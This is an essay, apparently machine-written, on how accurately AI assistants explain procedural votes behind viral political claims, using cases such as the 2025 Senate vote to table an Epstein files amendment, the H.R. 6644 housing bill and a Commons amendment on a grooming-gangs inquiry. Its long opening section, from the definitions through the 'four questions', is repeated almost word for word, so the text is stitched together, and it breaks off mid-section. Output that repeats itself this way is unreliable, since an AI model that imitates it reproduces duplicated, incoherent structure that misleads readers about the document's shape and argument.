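# Can Language Models Accurately Explain the Legislative Procedure Behind Viral Political Claims?

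## What a vote decides and what an accurate explanation must say

AI assistants are chatbots built on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Most can also search the web before they answer. People use them to check what they read about politics, including many short claims that a politician "voted for" or "voted against" something. Such claims spread widely through posts, images and campaign ads, but often the vote behind them was on a different question, such as whether to begin debating a bill. In 2026, for example, a Democratic group attacked Senator Susan Collins over Medicaid cuts. She had voted to take up the bill containing the cuts and then against passing it, as FactCheck.org pointed out in *Collins Did Not 'Support' OBBBA's Medicaid Cuts, as Democratic Ad Claims* (2026).

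Little research has tested whether assistants can explain such votes accurately and equally well for every party, and no published benchmark appears to be devoted to the problem. The evidence comes from related studies of chatbots on current news, models on legislative documents, and political neutrality. A reader needs to know what a correct explanation would contain before judging this evidence.

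A roll call is a vote in which the clerk records how each member voted. A substantive vote decides whether to adopt a bill, an amendment or a resolution, while a procedural vote decides how, when or whether the chamber will consider it.

### From introduction to law

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes a bill's usual route. A member introduces the bill, and the chamber sends it to the committee that covers its subject. This step, called referral, normally involves no vote. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair picks which ones to consider. If the committee acts on a bill, its members amend it at a meeting called a markup and then vote on whether to report it to the full chamber.

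In the House, most bills that reach the floor come up under "suspension of the rules". This procedure limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments, and requires two-thirds of those voting for passage, so a bill can win a majority and still fail. For most other bills, the House first votes on a special rule, a resolution that sets the time for debate and the amendments that members may offer. Before voting on the rule, members vote on the "previous question", which closes debate on the rule. After any amendments, there is usually a motion to recommit, which would send the bill back to committee and which only the minority party may offer. The House then votes on passage.

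The Senate works differently because its rules rarely limit debate. To take up a bill, senators must either agree unanimously or adopt a motion to proceed, and opponents can usually block both that motion and the bill itself by prolonging debate. Senators can limit debate through a vote called cloture, which for legislation requires three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2026) explains that up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow a successful cloture vote. Passage needs a simple majority, unless senators have agreed to require 60 votes in exchange for skipping the cloture process.

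Senators can get rid of an amendment with a motion to table it. The motion can't be debated and needs only a majority to pass, and its effect is to reject the amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate*. A yea vote on the motion is therefore a vote against the amendment. On January 30, 2026, for example, 67 senators opposed Senator Lee's amendment to strip all earmarks (money for particular local projects) from a spending bill by voting yea on a motion to table it.

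Both chambers must approve the same text before it goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the president does neither while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law.

H.R. 6644, a housing bill, went through nearly all of this in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) includes nine roll calls on it:

| Date | Question | Yeas–nays | What success did |
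|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Cloture on the motion to proceed | 84–6 | Limited debate on whether to take up the bill |
| March 4 | Motion to proceed | 90–8 | Took up the bill |
| March 10 | Cloture on a substitute amendment | 89–9 | Limited debate on a replacement text |
| March 11 | Substitute amendment | 84–10 | Adopted the replacement text |
| March 11 | Cloture on the bill | 82–11 | Limited debate on the amended bill |
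| March 12 | Passage | 89–10 | Passed the Senate's version |
| June 16 | Motion to proceed to the House's message | 87–8 | Took up the House's changes |
| June 18 | Cloture on the motion to concur with an amendment | 84–8 | Limited debate on the Senate's reply |
| June 22 | Motion to concur with an amendment | 85–5 | Approved the final text |

The House gave final approval the next day by a vote of 358 to 32, which ABC13 Houston covered in *House gives final approval to bipartisan housing bill aimed at lowering costs* (2026). President Trump let the ten days run out, and the bill became law on July 11, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill's bipartisan, bicameral housing expansion package becomes law* (2026).

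Only three of those nine votes approved any text, and the one that approved the final text was recorded as "On the Motion". Someone looking for the Senate's vote on passage would find the March 12 vote, which approved a version that the House later changed. Of the Senate's 282 roll calls in 2026 up to December 1, eight are labeled "On Passage of the Bill". Many of the others are plainly substantive, such as votes on amendments, resolutions and nominees, so the label is a poor way to identify substantive votes.

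### Where "procedural" and "substantive" run together

A senator who votes to take up a bill may still oppose the bill itself. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 for cloture on the motion to proceed to H.R. 2347, a tax bill about damages for sexual abuse. Ten days later it passed the bill 62 to 33, and some senators who had voted to open the debate voted against passage.

But a procedural vote can also stop a bill. Between February 12 and March 26, 2026, the Senate voted seven times on cloture on the motion to proceed to H.R. 7147, a spending bill. The motion failed each time, even though the yeas outnumbered the nays. On March 25, it failed 54 to 46 because it needed a three-fifths majority (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). Every Republican and one Democrat, John Fetterman, voted yea. None of the seven votes was on the bill itself, but the senators who withheld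 their support kept it off the floor for six weeks.

The kind of motion doesn't fix the threshold, either. Earlier the same afternoon, the Senate had rejected, 47 to 53, a motion to proceed to a resolution against a tax rule on wind and solar projects. The U.S. Senate's record of that vote gives the requirement as "1/2". The resolution came under the Congressional Review Act, which limits debate on such measures, so there was no filibuster to overcome.

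According to the Congressional Research Service's guide to the Senate floor, a bill that reaches a vote on passage is very likely to pass. Looking only at final votes can therefore mislead, because much of the contest takes place earlier. Political scientists call the power to decide what reaches a vote "agenda control." In the standard account, Cox and McCubbins's *Setting the Agenda* (2005), party leaders use it to stop policies their members dislike and to avoid votes that would split the party.

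*Defensive Agenda Control* (Carson, Madonna and Owens, 2011) gives a Senate example from January 1957. Senator Clinton Anderson had proposed letting a simple majority end debate, which would have taken the filibuster away from opponents of civil rights bills. Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, moved to table the proposal. His motion took precedence over Anderson's, and the Senate passed it 55 to 38, which killed the rules change. Moderates could vote to table without openly opposing the change, let alone civil rights. Senator Wayne Morse objected that the Senate would not be facing the question directly.

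One explanation for such votes is that voters find them hard to trace to a policy. Robert Byrd, who later became majority leader, said that a motion to table "obfuscates the issue" and that a senator can tell constituents afterwards that the vote was not on the merits. On this view, members can more easily avoid blame for procedural votes, so leaders can ask for more loyalty on them.

The evidence for that is mixed. *Majority Party Power and Procedural Motions in the U.S. Senate* (Smith, Ostrander and Pope, 2013) examined thousands of votes and found that motions to table produced no extra party influence and little political cover. Saving time looked like the better explanation. In the House, *Despite party pressures, House members' support for their leadership in procedural votes* (Carson, Crespin and Madonna, 2015) used emails in which Democratic leaders told members how the party wanted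 them to vote. They sent these emails most often on certain procedural votes. The most liberal members complied nearly every time, and moderates were much less reliable. The paper suggests that one reason is that opponents attack a member's whole voting record, as when Republicans in 2010 accused Representative Martin Heinrich of voting with Speaker Nancy Pelosi 97% of the time. A total like that can include procedural votes without anyone having to explain them.

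Leaders can also use the uncertainty against the other side. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that a majority can portray senators who vote against cloture as opponents of the underlying measure. So the same kind of vote may protect one member and embarrass another. The disagreement is over why members use these motions, not over what the motions do. An assistant that tells a reader "she hid behind a procedural vote" goes beyond the record and asserts a contested theory about motive.

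### Four questions and two errors

An accurate explanation of a vote should answer four questions:

1. What question did the presiding officer put to the chamber?
2. What would a yes have done, and what would a no have done?
3. Could one member's vote have changed the result?
4. What happened to the measure afterwards?

The March 25 vote on H.R. 7147 decided whether to limit debate on taking up the bill. If the motion had succeeded, the Senate would have decided whether to take up the bill after at most 30 more hours of consideration. The motion fell six votes short, too many for any single senator to have changed the outcome, so debate remained open and the bill stayed off the floor.

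Answering the third question requires the threshold as well as the tally. On September 15, 2026, a cloture vote on a bill to regulate digital commodities went 49 to 50, a one-vote difference, but fell eleven votes short of the required 60. On May 13, a motion to proceed to a resolution on debt collection needed only a majority and failed 50 to 50, so one senator switching from nay to yea would have carried it. The answer indicates a member's effect on the outcome, but it doesn't excuse the vote, because a senator whose nay made no difference still chose to cast it.

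The fourth question often can't be answered from roll calls. The Senate's list has no entry for H.R. 7147 after March 26, but we can infer little about the bill's fate from that, because the Senate can approve a measure by voice vote or unanimous consent, and neither records individual positions. An explanation has to draw on the bill's later history as well, or state that the question is open.

Skipping these questions can lead to two opposite errors. One is to accept "voted against X" without qualification when the member voted against ending debate on X, voted to table it, or voted no on one version and yes on another. The other is to dismiss the vote as "only procedural" when it kept the measure from ever reaching a decision. I think most readers are more likely to miss the second error because it sounds like expertise. The correction "this was a vote on cloture" is true, but on its own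 it can leave readers believing that nothing was at stake.

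## What a vote decides and what an accurate explanation must say

AI assistants are chatbots built on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Most can also search the web before they answer. People use them to check what they read about politics, including short, widely shared claims that a politician "voted for" or "voted against" something. Often the vote behind such a claim was on a different question, such as whether to begin debating a bill. In 2026, for example, a Democratic group attacked Senator Susan Collins over Medicaid cuts. She had voted to take up the bill containing them but then voted against passing it, according to FactCheck.org's *Collins Did Not 'Support' OBBBA's Medicaid Cuts, as Democratic Ad Claims* (2026).

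Researchers have barely tested whether assistants can explain such votes accurately and equally well for every party. No published benchmark appears to deal specifically with procedural votes. The evidence comes from related studies of how chatbots handle current news, how models handle legislative documents, and whether models are politically neutral. To judge this evidence, a reader first has to know what a correct explanation would contain.

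A roll call is a vote in which the clerk records how each member voted. A substantive vote decides whether to adopt a bill, an amendment or a resolution, while a procedural vote decides whether, when or how the chamber will consider it.

### From introduction to law

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual route for a bill. A member introduces the bill, and the chamber sends it to the committee that covers its subject. This step, called referral, normally involves no vote. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair chooses which ones get attention. If the committee acts on a bill, its members amend it at a meeting called a markup and then vote on whether to report it to the full chamber.

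In the House, most bills that reach the floor come up under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars amendments. Passage then requires two-thirds of those voting, so a bill can win a majority and still fail. For most other bills, the House first votes on a special rule, a resolution that sets the time for debate and the amendments members may offer. Just before voting on the rule, members vote on the "previous question", which closes debate on it. After any amendments to the bill, there is usually a motion to send it back to committee, called a motion to recommit, which only the minority party may offer. The House then votes on passage.

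The Senate works differently because its rules rarely limit debate. To take up a bill, senators must either agree unanimously or adopt a motion to proceed, and opponents can usually filibuster both that motion and the bill itself. Senators can end a filibuster through cloture, a vote to limit debate. For legislation, cloture takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2026). Passage then needs a simple majority, unless senators have agreed to require 60 votes in exchange for a faster process.

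Senators can get rid of an amendment with a motion to table, which cannot be debated and needs only a majority to pass. The motion's effect "is to reject the amendment", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate*, so a yea is a vote against the amendment. On January 30, 2026, for example, 67 senators voted yea on tabling Senator Lee's amendment to strike all earmarks (money for particular local projects) from a spending bill. If the motion had failed, the amendment would have stayed before the Senate, undecided.

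Both chambers must approve the same text before it goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law, except in some cases where Congress has adjourned.

H.R. 6644, a housing bill, covered most of this ground in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) includes nine roll calls on it:

| Date | Question | Yeas–nays | Effect |
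|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Cloture on the motion to proceed | 84–6 | Limited debate on whether to take up the bill |
| March 4 | Motion to proceed | 90–8 | Took up the bill |
| March 10 | Cloture on a substitute amendment | 89–9 | Limited debate on a replacement text |
| March 11 | Substitute amendment | 84–10 | Adopted the replacement text |
| March 11 | Cloture on the bill | 82–11 | Limited debate on the amended bill |
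| March 12 | Passage | 89–10 | Passed the Senate's version |
| June 16 | Motion to proceed to the House's message | 87–8 | Took up the House's changes |
| June 18 | Cloture on the motion to concur with an amendment | 84–8 | Limited debate on the Senate's reply |
| June 22 | Motion to concur with an amendment | 85–5 | Approved the final text |

The House gave final approval the next day by a vote of 358 to 32, covered in ABC13 Houston's *House gives final approval to bipartisan housing bill aimed at lowering costs* (2026). President Trump neither signed nor vetoed the bill within the ten days, so it became law on July 11, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill's bipartisan, bicameral housing expansion package becomes law* (2026).

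Only three of those nine votes approved any text, and the clerk recorded the one that approved the final text as a vote "On the Motion". Someone looking for the Senate's vote on passage would find the March 12 vote, which approved a version that the House later changed. Of the Senate's 282 roll calls in 2026 up to December 1, only eight are labeled "On Passage of the Bill". Many of the others are also substantive, such as votes on amendments, resolutions and nominees, so the label is a poor way to separate substantive votes from procedural ones.

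### Where "procedural" and "substantive" run together

A senator can vote to take up a bill and still oppose it. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 for cloture on the motion to proceed to H.R. 2347, a bill to exempt certain damages for sexual acts from income tax. Ten days later it passed an amended version 62 to 33. Some senators who had voted to open the debate voted against passage.

But a procedural vote can also be decisive. Between February 12 and March 26, 2026, the Senate voted seven times on cloture on the motion to proceed to H.R. 7147, a spending bill. Cloture failed each time, even though the yeas outnumbered the nays. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) lists the March 25 vote as rejected, with 54 yeas, 46 nays and a three-fifths majority required. Every Republican and one Democrat, John Fetterman, voted yea. None of the seven votes was on the bill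 itself, but each stopped the Senate from taking it up.

The same kind of motion can need different majorities. Earlier that afternoon, the Senate had voted on a motion to proceed to a resolution against a tax rule on wind and solar projects. The U.S. Senate lists the requirement for that vote as "1/2". The resolution came under the Congressional Review Act, which limits debate on such measures, so its supporters did not have to overcome a filibuster. The motion still failed, 47 to 53.

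According to the Congressional Research Service's guide to the Senate floor, a bill that reaches a vote on passage is very likely to pass, so looking only at final votes can be misleading. Much of the contest takes place earlier, over what reaches that vote. Political scientists call power over this "agenda control." In the standard account, Cox and McCubbins's *Setting the Agenda* (2005), party leaders use it to stop policies their members dislike and to avoid votes that would split the party.

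Carson, Madonna and Owens (2011), in *Defensive Agenda Control*, describe a Senate example from January 1957. Senator Clinton Anderson had proposed letting a simple majority end debate, which would have taken the filibuster away from opponents of civil rights bills. Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, moved to table the proposal. His motion took precedence and passed 55 to 38, killing the rules change. Moderates could vote to table without declaring themselves against the change or against civil rights. Senator Wayne Morse complained that the Senate would not be facing the question directly.

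One explanation for the use of procedural votes is that voters find them hard to trace to a policy. Robert Byrd, who later became majority leader, said that a motion to table "obfuscates the issue" and that a senator can tell constituents afterwards that the vote was not on the merits. On this view, procedural votes protect members from constituents' criticism, and leaders can ask for more loyalty on them.

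The evidence for that is mixed. *Majority Party Power and Procedural Motions in the U.S. Senate* (Smith, Ostrander and Pope, 2013) examined thousands of votes and found that motions to table brought no extra party influence and little political cover. Saving time seemed to better explain why senators use them. For the House, *Despite party pressures, House members' support for their leadership in procedural votes* (Carson, Crespin and Madonna, 2015) used emails in which Democratic leaders told members how the party wanted them to vote. Leaders sent these emails most often on certain procedural votes. The most liberal members complied nearly every time, but moderates were much less reliable. The researchers suggest this is because opponents attack a member's whole record. In 2010, for example, Republicans accused Representative Martin Heinrich of voting with Speaker Nancy Pelosi 97% of the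 time. A figure like that can include procedural votes without anyone having to explain them.

Leaders can also use the ambiguity against the other side. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that a majority can portray senators who vote against cloture as opponents of the underlying measure. So the same kind of vote may protect one member and embarrass another. The scholars largely agree on what these motions do but disagree about why members use them. An assistant that tells a reader "she hid behind a procedural vote" goes beyond the record and asserts a contested theory of motive.

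### Four questions and two errors

An accurate explanation of a vote should answer four questions:

1. What question did the presiding officer put to the chamber?
2. What would a yes have done, and what would a no have done?
3. Could one member's vote have changed the result?
4. What happened to the measure afterwards?

The March 25 vote on H.R. 7147 was on whether to limit debate on taking up the bill. Sixty yeas would have limited that debate to at most 30 more hours, after which senators would have decided whether to take up the bill. Fewer than 60 left the debate open and kept the bill off the floor. The motion fell six votes short, so no single senator could have changed the result.

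Answering the third question requires the threshold as well as the tally. On September 15, 2026, a cloture vote on a bill to regulate digital commodities failed 49 to 50. It needed 60 votes, so one switched nay would not have changed the result. On May 13, a motion to proceed to a resolution on debt collection failed 50 to 50. It needed only a majority, so one switched nay would have carried it. The question is only about a member's effect on the outcome, and a senator whose nay made no difference still chose to vote that way.

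Roll calls alone often can't answer the fourth question. The Senate's list has no entry for H.R. 7147 after March 26, but the Senate could still have approved the bill by voice vote or unanimous consent, neither of which records individual positions. An explanation must also draw on the bill's later history or state that the question is unresolved.

Skipping these questions leads to two opposite errors. One is to accept the claim "voted against X" when the member voted against ending debate on X, or voted no on one version and yes on another. The other is to dismiss the vote as "only procedural" when it kept the measure from reaching a decision. The second error is probably harder to spot because it sounds like expertise. A correction that stops at "this was a vote on cloture" is true, but it can leave the reader believing nothing was at stake.

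An explanation can also fail by adding nothing. One example is *Senate vote senate-118-1-227*, OurCongress' page about a 2023 cloture vote. OurCongress is a voter-information site that warns its summaries may be AI-generated. A line at the top of the page describes the vote as one on ending debate, but the passage headed "What this vote does" gives only the official question, the bill number and the outcome. It doesn't explain what a yes or a no would have done. The site also calculates the threshold as three-fifths of the 82 senators voting, or 50. It labels the figure approximate and prints the usual rule beside it, but under that formula any count from 50 to 59 yeas would appear to be enough when 60 are required.

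### How an assistant arrives at an answer

A language model answers in part by producing wording that fits the question and the patterns it learned in training, rather than by looking votes up in a table. News coverage of a famous bill focuses on its passage and may barely mention the motion before it, so the model can substitute the well-known vote for the one the user means. It can also confuse the American use of "table" with the British one, which means to put a proposal forward. Votes held after training ended are missing from what it learned. Most assistants therefore add retrieval, in which software searches for pages and passes a selection to the model. For a viral claim, the search may return many copies of the claim and a few party press releases but miss the roll-call page, which gives a bill number and few of the words people use. The search may also find the right bill but the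 wrong vote, as could happen with H.R. 6644, which had nine votes in the Senate alone.

The model then writes an answer from the question, the retrieved pages and its training, and it can make mistakes even when it has retrieved the right record. It may read a yea vote on tabling a proposal as support for it, or assume that a 54 to 46 vote succeeded. The user's question may also contain a false premise, such as a passage vote that never took place. If asked why a senator "voted against passing" H.R. 7147 on March 25, a model may explain the senator's reasons without correcting the mistake. All these failures look the same to the reader, who sees a fluent paragraph with a wrong vote in it. To tell them apart, a tester needs to see which pages the assistant retrieved as well as what it wrote.

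## Votes that set a proposal aside: the Epstein files amendment and a British inquiry amendment

Democrats spent more than $36 million during the 2026 midterm campaigns on ads about Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender, according to Knox's *Democrats have spent $36 million on Epstein-related ads in midterm elections* (2026). In Alaska and Maine, the attacks were based on a single Senate roll-call vote. On September 10, 2025, senators voted 51 to 49 to table an amendment that would have forced the Justice Department to publish its Epstein files.

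Mary Peltola, the Democratic challenger in Alaska, ran an ad accusing Senator Dan Sullivan of casting "the deciding vote" to keep the files hidden. In Maine, WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), ran an ad in which a retired teacher says Senator Susan Collins "voted to cover up the Epstein files". Both senators voted to table the amendment, but the effect of that vote is disputed.

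### What the motion did

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had offered the amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which sets military policy. He also filed for cloture on it, which would have forced a Senate vote within days, according to Roll Call's *Schumer looks to force Epstein vote into NDAA debate* (2025). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, called the amendment "a political stunt" and said "we'll dispose of it", The Washington Times (2025) reported.

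In the Congressional Record (2025), the official transcript, Thune moves to table amendment 3849, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asks for a recorded vote, and the clerk calls the roll. All 51 yeas came from Republicans. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, voted nay with every Democrat.

Senate rules made it easy to table Schumer's amendment. According to *Senate Procedure*, the Government Publishing Office's collection of Senate precedents, any senator may move to table a pending question once the presiding officer recognizes them. The motion allows no debate, needs only a majority, and takes precedence over motions to amend the proposal or send it to committee. Schumer's cloture filing did not protect the amendment, because senators may table an amendment even after someone has filed for cloture on it. A unanimous agreement to vote on the amendment itself would have ruled out tabling,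 but Schumer had none.

A successful motion to table is a "final disposition" of the matter. Tabling an amendment also disposes of any changes pending to it, but not of the underlying bill, so the defense bill stayed before the Senate. Senators can return to something they have tabled only by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Minority Rights and Senate Procedures*. They can still put the same demand in a different bill, as Congress did with the Epstein files two months later.

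Collins and Sullivan helped to defeat the amendment without having to vote on it directly, so it would be wrong to answer the ads by saying that they "only voted on procedure".

Immediately after the roll call, Thune made it harder to offer another such amendment. He introduced a series of amendments that would have changed the bill's effective date to one day after enactment, then two days, and so on up to six. The stated purpose of the first was "To improve the bill". Senators call this tactic "filling the amendment tree", in which the majority leader uses up the available slots so that nobody else can offer an amendment. The Washington Times described it as the usual practice.

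Reputable accounts differ on what the Senate tabled. Roll Call reported that it was Schumer's cloture motion, but the Congressional Record and the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's daily log, *Wednesday, September 10, 2025* (2025), show that it was the amendment. Tabling only the cloture motion would have left the amendment before the Senate. FactCheck.org's article on the Alaska ads, *Alaska Senate Candidates Attempt to Link Each Other to Epstein* (2026), says Sullivan voted against "considering" the amendment, which is milder than saying he voted to kill it. An assistant could accurately repeat and cite Roll Call or FactCheck.org and still misdescribe the vote.

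### The "deciding vote"

Fifty-one senators voted to table, so Sullivan's was no more "the deciding vote" than any of the others, and Collins's opponents could have made the same claim about her.

If one of the 51 had voted nay, the count would have been 50 to 50. The Constitution lets the vice president vote when the senators are equally divided, so JD Vance could have voted yea and carried the motion 51 to 50. If he had not voted, the motion would have failed, because under the Senate's precedents a motion to table fails on a tie.

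| Change to the actual vote | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–49 | Amendment tabled |
| One yea doesn't vote | 50–49 | Amendment tabled |
| One yea becomes a nay | 50–50 | Motion fails unless the vice president votes yea |
| Two yeas become nays | 49–51 | Motion fails, and the vice president has no vote |

Sullivan alone could have saved the amendment only if Vance had been absent or had declined to help his own party's leader. Either was possible, but an ad that calls Sullivan's vote decisive depends on one of them. Sullivan and Collins together could have saved the amendment whatever Vance did, so a claim about both senators would have been stronger.

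Had the motion to table failed, the amendment would only have remained pending, and its opponents could have prolonged debate until Schumer found 60 votes for cloture. Only 49 senators had voted against tabling. Even if the Senate had adopted it, the provision would have had to survive negotiations with the House over the defense bill. Sullivan said at the time that Schumer knew it would be "stripped out".

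The timing also weakens the claim. President Trump signed that year's defense bill on December 18, 2025, about a month after he signed a separate law on the Epstein files. Even if the amendment had survived every stage, it would probably have taken effect later than that law. FactCheck.org's description of the amendment as one that would have released the files earlier therefore looks doubtful. Adopting the amendment might have put more pressure on the administration to act sooner, but a roll call can't establish that.

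### "Hidden" and "cover up"

On November 18, 2025, the House passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act by 427 to 1. The act required the Justice Department to publish its unclassified Epstein records in searchable form, much as Schumer's amendment would have. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, and Trump signed it on November 19, ten weeks after the vote to table.

This history is the main reason fact-checkers objected to the ads. FactCheck.org called Peltola's accusation misleading because Sullivan later supported the release. Its article *Democratic Ads Misleadingly Connect Susan Collins to Epstein* (Gore, 2026) reached the same verdict on the Maine ads. *Ad misleads on Susan Collins’ Epstein files votes* (Sherman, 2026), from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, rated WinSenate's ad False. A Bangor Daily News check, published as The Maine Monitor's *Epstein attack ad on Susan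 Collins oversells its biggest claims*, was milder, finding that the ad "overstates the impact of one vote".

PolitiFact's False rating covered both the claim about the vote and WinSenate's claim that Epstein's "business partner" had given $3 million to a pro-Collins super PAC. Sherman found no proof that the donor and Epstein were business partners. An assistant that cites the rating to a reader who asks only about the vote should explain that it covered both claims.

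The Democrats' case is stronger than the word "False" suggests. The day after the vote, the Maine Democratic Party's *ICYMI* press release said that Collins had "voted to block an amendment demanding the release of the Epstein files", which is accurate. Its headline, "Susan Collins Votes to Block Release of Epstein Files", is less precise because it describes one blocked attempt as a blocked release. Just before the House vote in November, the party's *Reminder* argued that what mattered was her choice when she "first had the chance", whatever the Senate did next.

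This argument has some merit. Trump was trying to quiet calls for the files' release in the summer of 2025, and he dropped his opposition to the legislation on November 16, two days before the House passed it. A Republican senator's support after that date is weak evidence of what the senator would have done while Trump was still resisting. Republicans could, however, vote against setting the amendment aside in September, as Hawley and Paul did.

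Collins and Sullivan gave their own explanations. Collins said that the amendment didn't belong in a defense bill, and that the Appropriations Committee, which she chairs, had unanimously approved a similar provision in July. She blamed Democrats for keeping that provision off the floor. But according to Sherman, the July measure directed the Justice Department to preserve the files and report to lawmakers. It did not order the department to publish them, so it was less similar than Collins suggested. Sullivan's office had said in July that the department should release as much as possible while protecting victims, and in September he accused Schumer of using Epstein's crimes as "a political pawn".

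None of this changes the effect of their votes, but it is relevant to the accusation of a "cover up", which is about motive. The roll call can't prove or disprove a motive.

The corrections can also overstate the record. FactCheck.org wrote that Sullivan "voted", along with every other senator, for the November bill. But there was no roll call, so the record shows only that Sullivan and Collins let the bill pass. The error is small, but it could mislead someone who looks up Collins's November vote, finds nothing and concludes that she avoided voting.

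On December 2, 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a second bill to disclose the Epstein files, a day after the House approved it 419 to 4 (Carter, 2026, *Senate unanimously passes new Epstein files disclosure bill*). The bill would open the Justice Department to lawsuits over certain redactions, according to News From The States' *Trump's DOJ could be sued over handling of Epstein files* (2026). Survivors, state attorneys general and members of Congress could sue over records the department has withheld. The White House had not said whether Trump would sign the bill, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate unanimously passes bill compelling release of more Epstein files*.

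So someone could fairly say in late 2026 that parts of the files were still hidden. That doesn't support the ads, because the department made those redactions after Congress had ordered it to publish, and the September 2025 vote didn't authorize them.

A short, accurate answer about Sullivan might be: "He was one of 51 Republicans who voted to kill an amendment requiring the release of the files. If he had switched his vote, the result would have been a tie, and the amendment would have survived unless the vice president voted to kill it. Ten weeks later, a law requiring their release passed the Senate without objection." The same answer works for Collins with the pronouns changed. There appears to be no published record of how assistants answer these claims, so it isn't known how often their answers come close to this one.

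### A tabled impeachment

The House has the same motion, and its use can lead to misleading claims about Democrats too. In June 2025 Representative Al Green, a Texas Democrat, forced a vote on a resolution to impeach Trump for ordering strikes on Iran without approval from Congress. On June 24 the House voted 344 to 79 to table it, with 216 Republicans and 128 Democrats in favor.

A post could easily say that 128 Democrats "voted against impeaching Trump" or "saved" him. The first version is partly right, because a yea helped to kill the resolution, and Democrats who voted that way can't reasonably call their vote neutral. But the vote doesn't show that they approved of the strikes or thought that Trump had done nothing impeachable. A member could believe that impeachment should follow an investigation, or that forcing a vote with no chance of success would only help the president.

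The 79 nays are also ambiguous. A nay was a vote to keep the resolution under consideration. Some members who voted nay may have wanted to impeach Trump that day, while others may have preferred to send the resolution to a committee, which also avoids a direct vote.

The claim that Democrats "saved" Trump is wrong because the motion would still have passed, 216 to 207, if all 128 Democrats had switched their votes. In the Senate vote on the Epstein amendment, by contrast, two Republicans could have changed the result. An assistant that checks whether Sullivan's vote was decisive should do the same for a Democrat accused of rescuing Trump, and it should say just as clearly in both cases that the legislator voted to kill the measure.

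### A British vote "against an inquiry"

The House of Commons has a different way to set a bill aside at second reading, the stage after introduction when MPs debate the bill's general principles. Opponents can vote no at the end of the debate, but they can also propose a reasoned amendment. This replaces the motion to give the bill a second reading with a statement that the House declines to do so, and why. If MPs adopt the amendment, the bill doesn't get its second reading and in practice goes no further.

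On January 8, 2025, the Conservatives proposed an amendment to block the Labour government's Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill at its second reading. The amendment objected to the bill's effects on schools and called on the government to develop new proposals, including a national statutory inquiry into grooming gangs, groups of men who had sexually exploited children in several English towns. MPs rejected the amendment by 364 to 111, and the bill passed its second reading. Critics of the government then accused Labour MPs of voting against an inquiry.

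The Conservatives had an argument for describing the vote that way. An opposition party controls little of the Commons' time, and this was a chance to make MPs take a position. The amendment explicitly called for an inquiry, so every MP who voted no voted against a text that included that call.

Labour called the inquiry amendment a wrecking amendment because it would have stopped all the bill's measures to protect children, such as registers of children not in school. Ministers also argued that they should first carry out the recommendations of an earlier national inquiry into child sexual abuse, which reported in 2022. On this reading, a Labour MP who wanted a new inquiry still had a good reason to vote no.

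Each description covers only part of an amendment that did two things. MPs voted on it as a whole, so the result can't separate their views on the inquiry from their views on the bill. The reverse accusation, that Conservative MPs "voted against protecting children", has the same flaw. An assistant that corrects only one accusation would treat the parties unevenly.

The amendment would have stopped the bill if it had passed, but it wouldn't have created an inquiry. Ministers set up statutory inquiries under the Inquiries Act 2005, and they could have ignored the amendment's call for one, although that would have been politically difficult after losing a Commons vote. The amendment's defeat didn't rule out an inquiry either. In June 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national one after a review by Louise Casey recommended it. The claim "MPs blocked an inquiry" is therefore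 inaccurate. An accurate version is "MPs voted down an amendment calling for an inquiry", provided the reader also learns that the amendment would have blocked the bill.

At least 127 of the MPs who voted no would have had to switch sides for the amendment to pass, so no single MP decided the result. A post can fairly criticize how one MP voted, but it can't fairly blame that MP for the outcome.

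In Britain, to "table" an amendment means to propose it, so an American reader might take a correct British report that the Conservatives "tabled" an amendment on grooming gangs to mean that they killed it. Winston Churchill described a wartime case of this confusion in his memoirs. British staff officers wanted to "table" a paper because it was urgent, but their American colleagues thought this meant shelving it, and the two sides argued at length before discovering that they agreed.

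The Epstein vote would be a simple test of whether an assistant can distinguish the American and British senses of "table." An assistant asked who tabled Schumer's amendment should answer Thune if it is using the American sense and Schumer if it is using the British one.

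## Votes on whether to take up a bill: Medicaid cuts and the stock-trading ban

A motion to table gets rid of a proposal already before the Senate. Other votes come earlier and decide whether the Senate will start work on a bill. In 2026, each party used such a vote to attack a senator.

Democrats accused Susan Collins of supporting the largest Medicaid cut in history. She had voted to take up the bill containing the cut. In November, the Senate Republicans' official X account wrote that Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, "voted against a stock trading ban". Baldwin had voted against ending debate on whether to take up a bill that restricted stock trading. The motion Collins supported needed a simple majority, while the one Baldwin opposed needed 60 votes.

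### Two routes to the Senate floor

The Senate usually votes twice before taking up a contested bill. The first vote is on cloture, a motion to close debate on whether to take up the bill, and needs 60 yeas. The second is on the motion to proceed, which takes up the bill, and needs only a majority.

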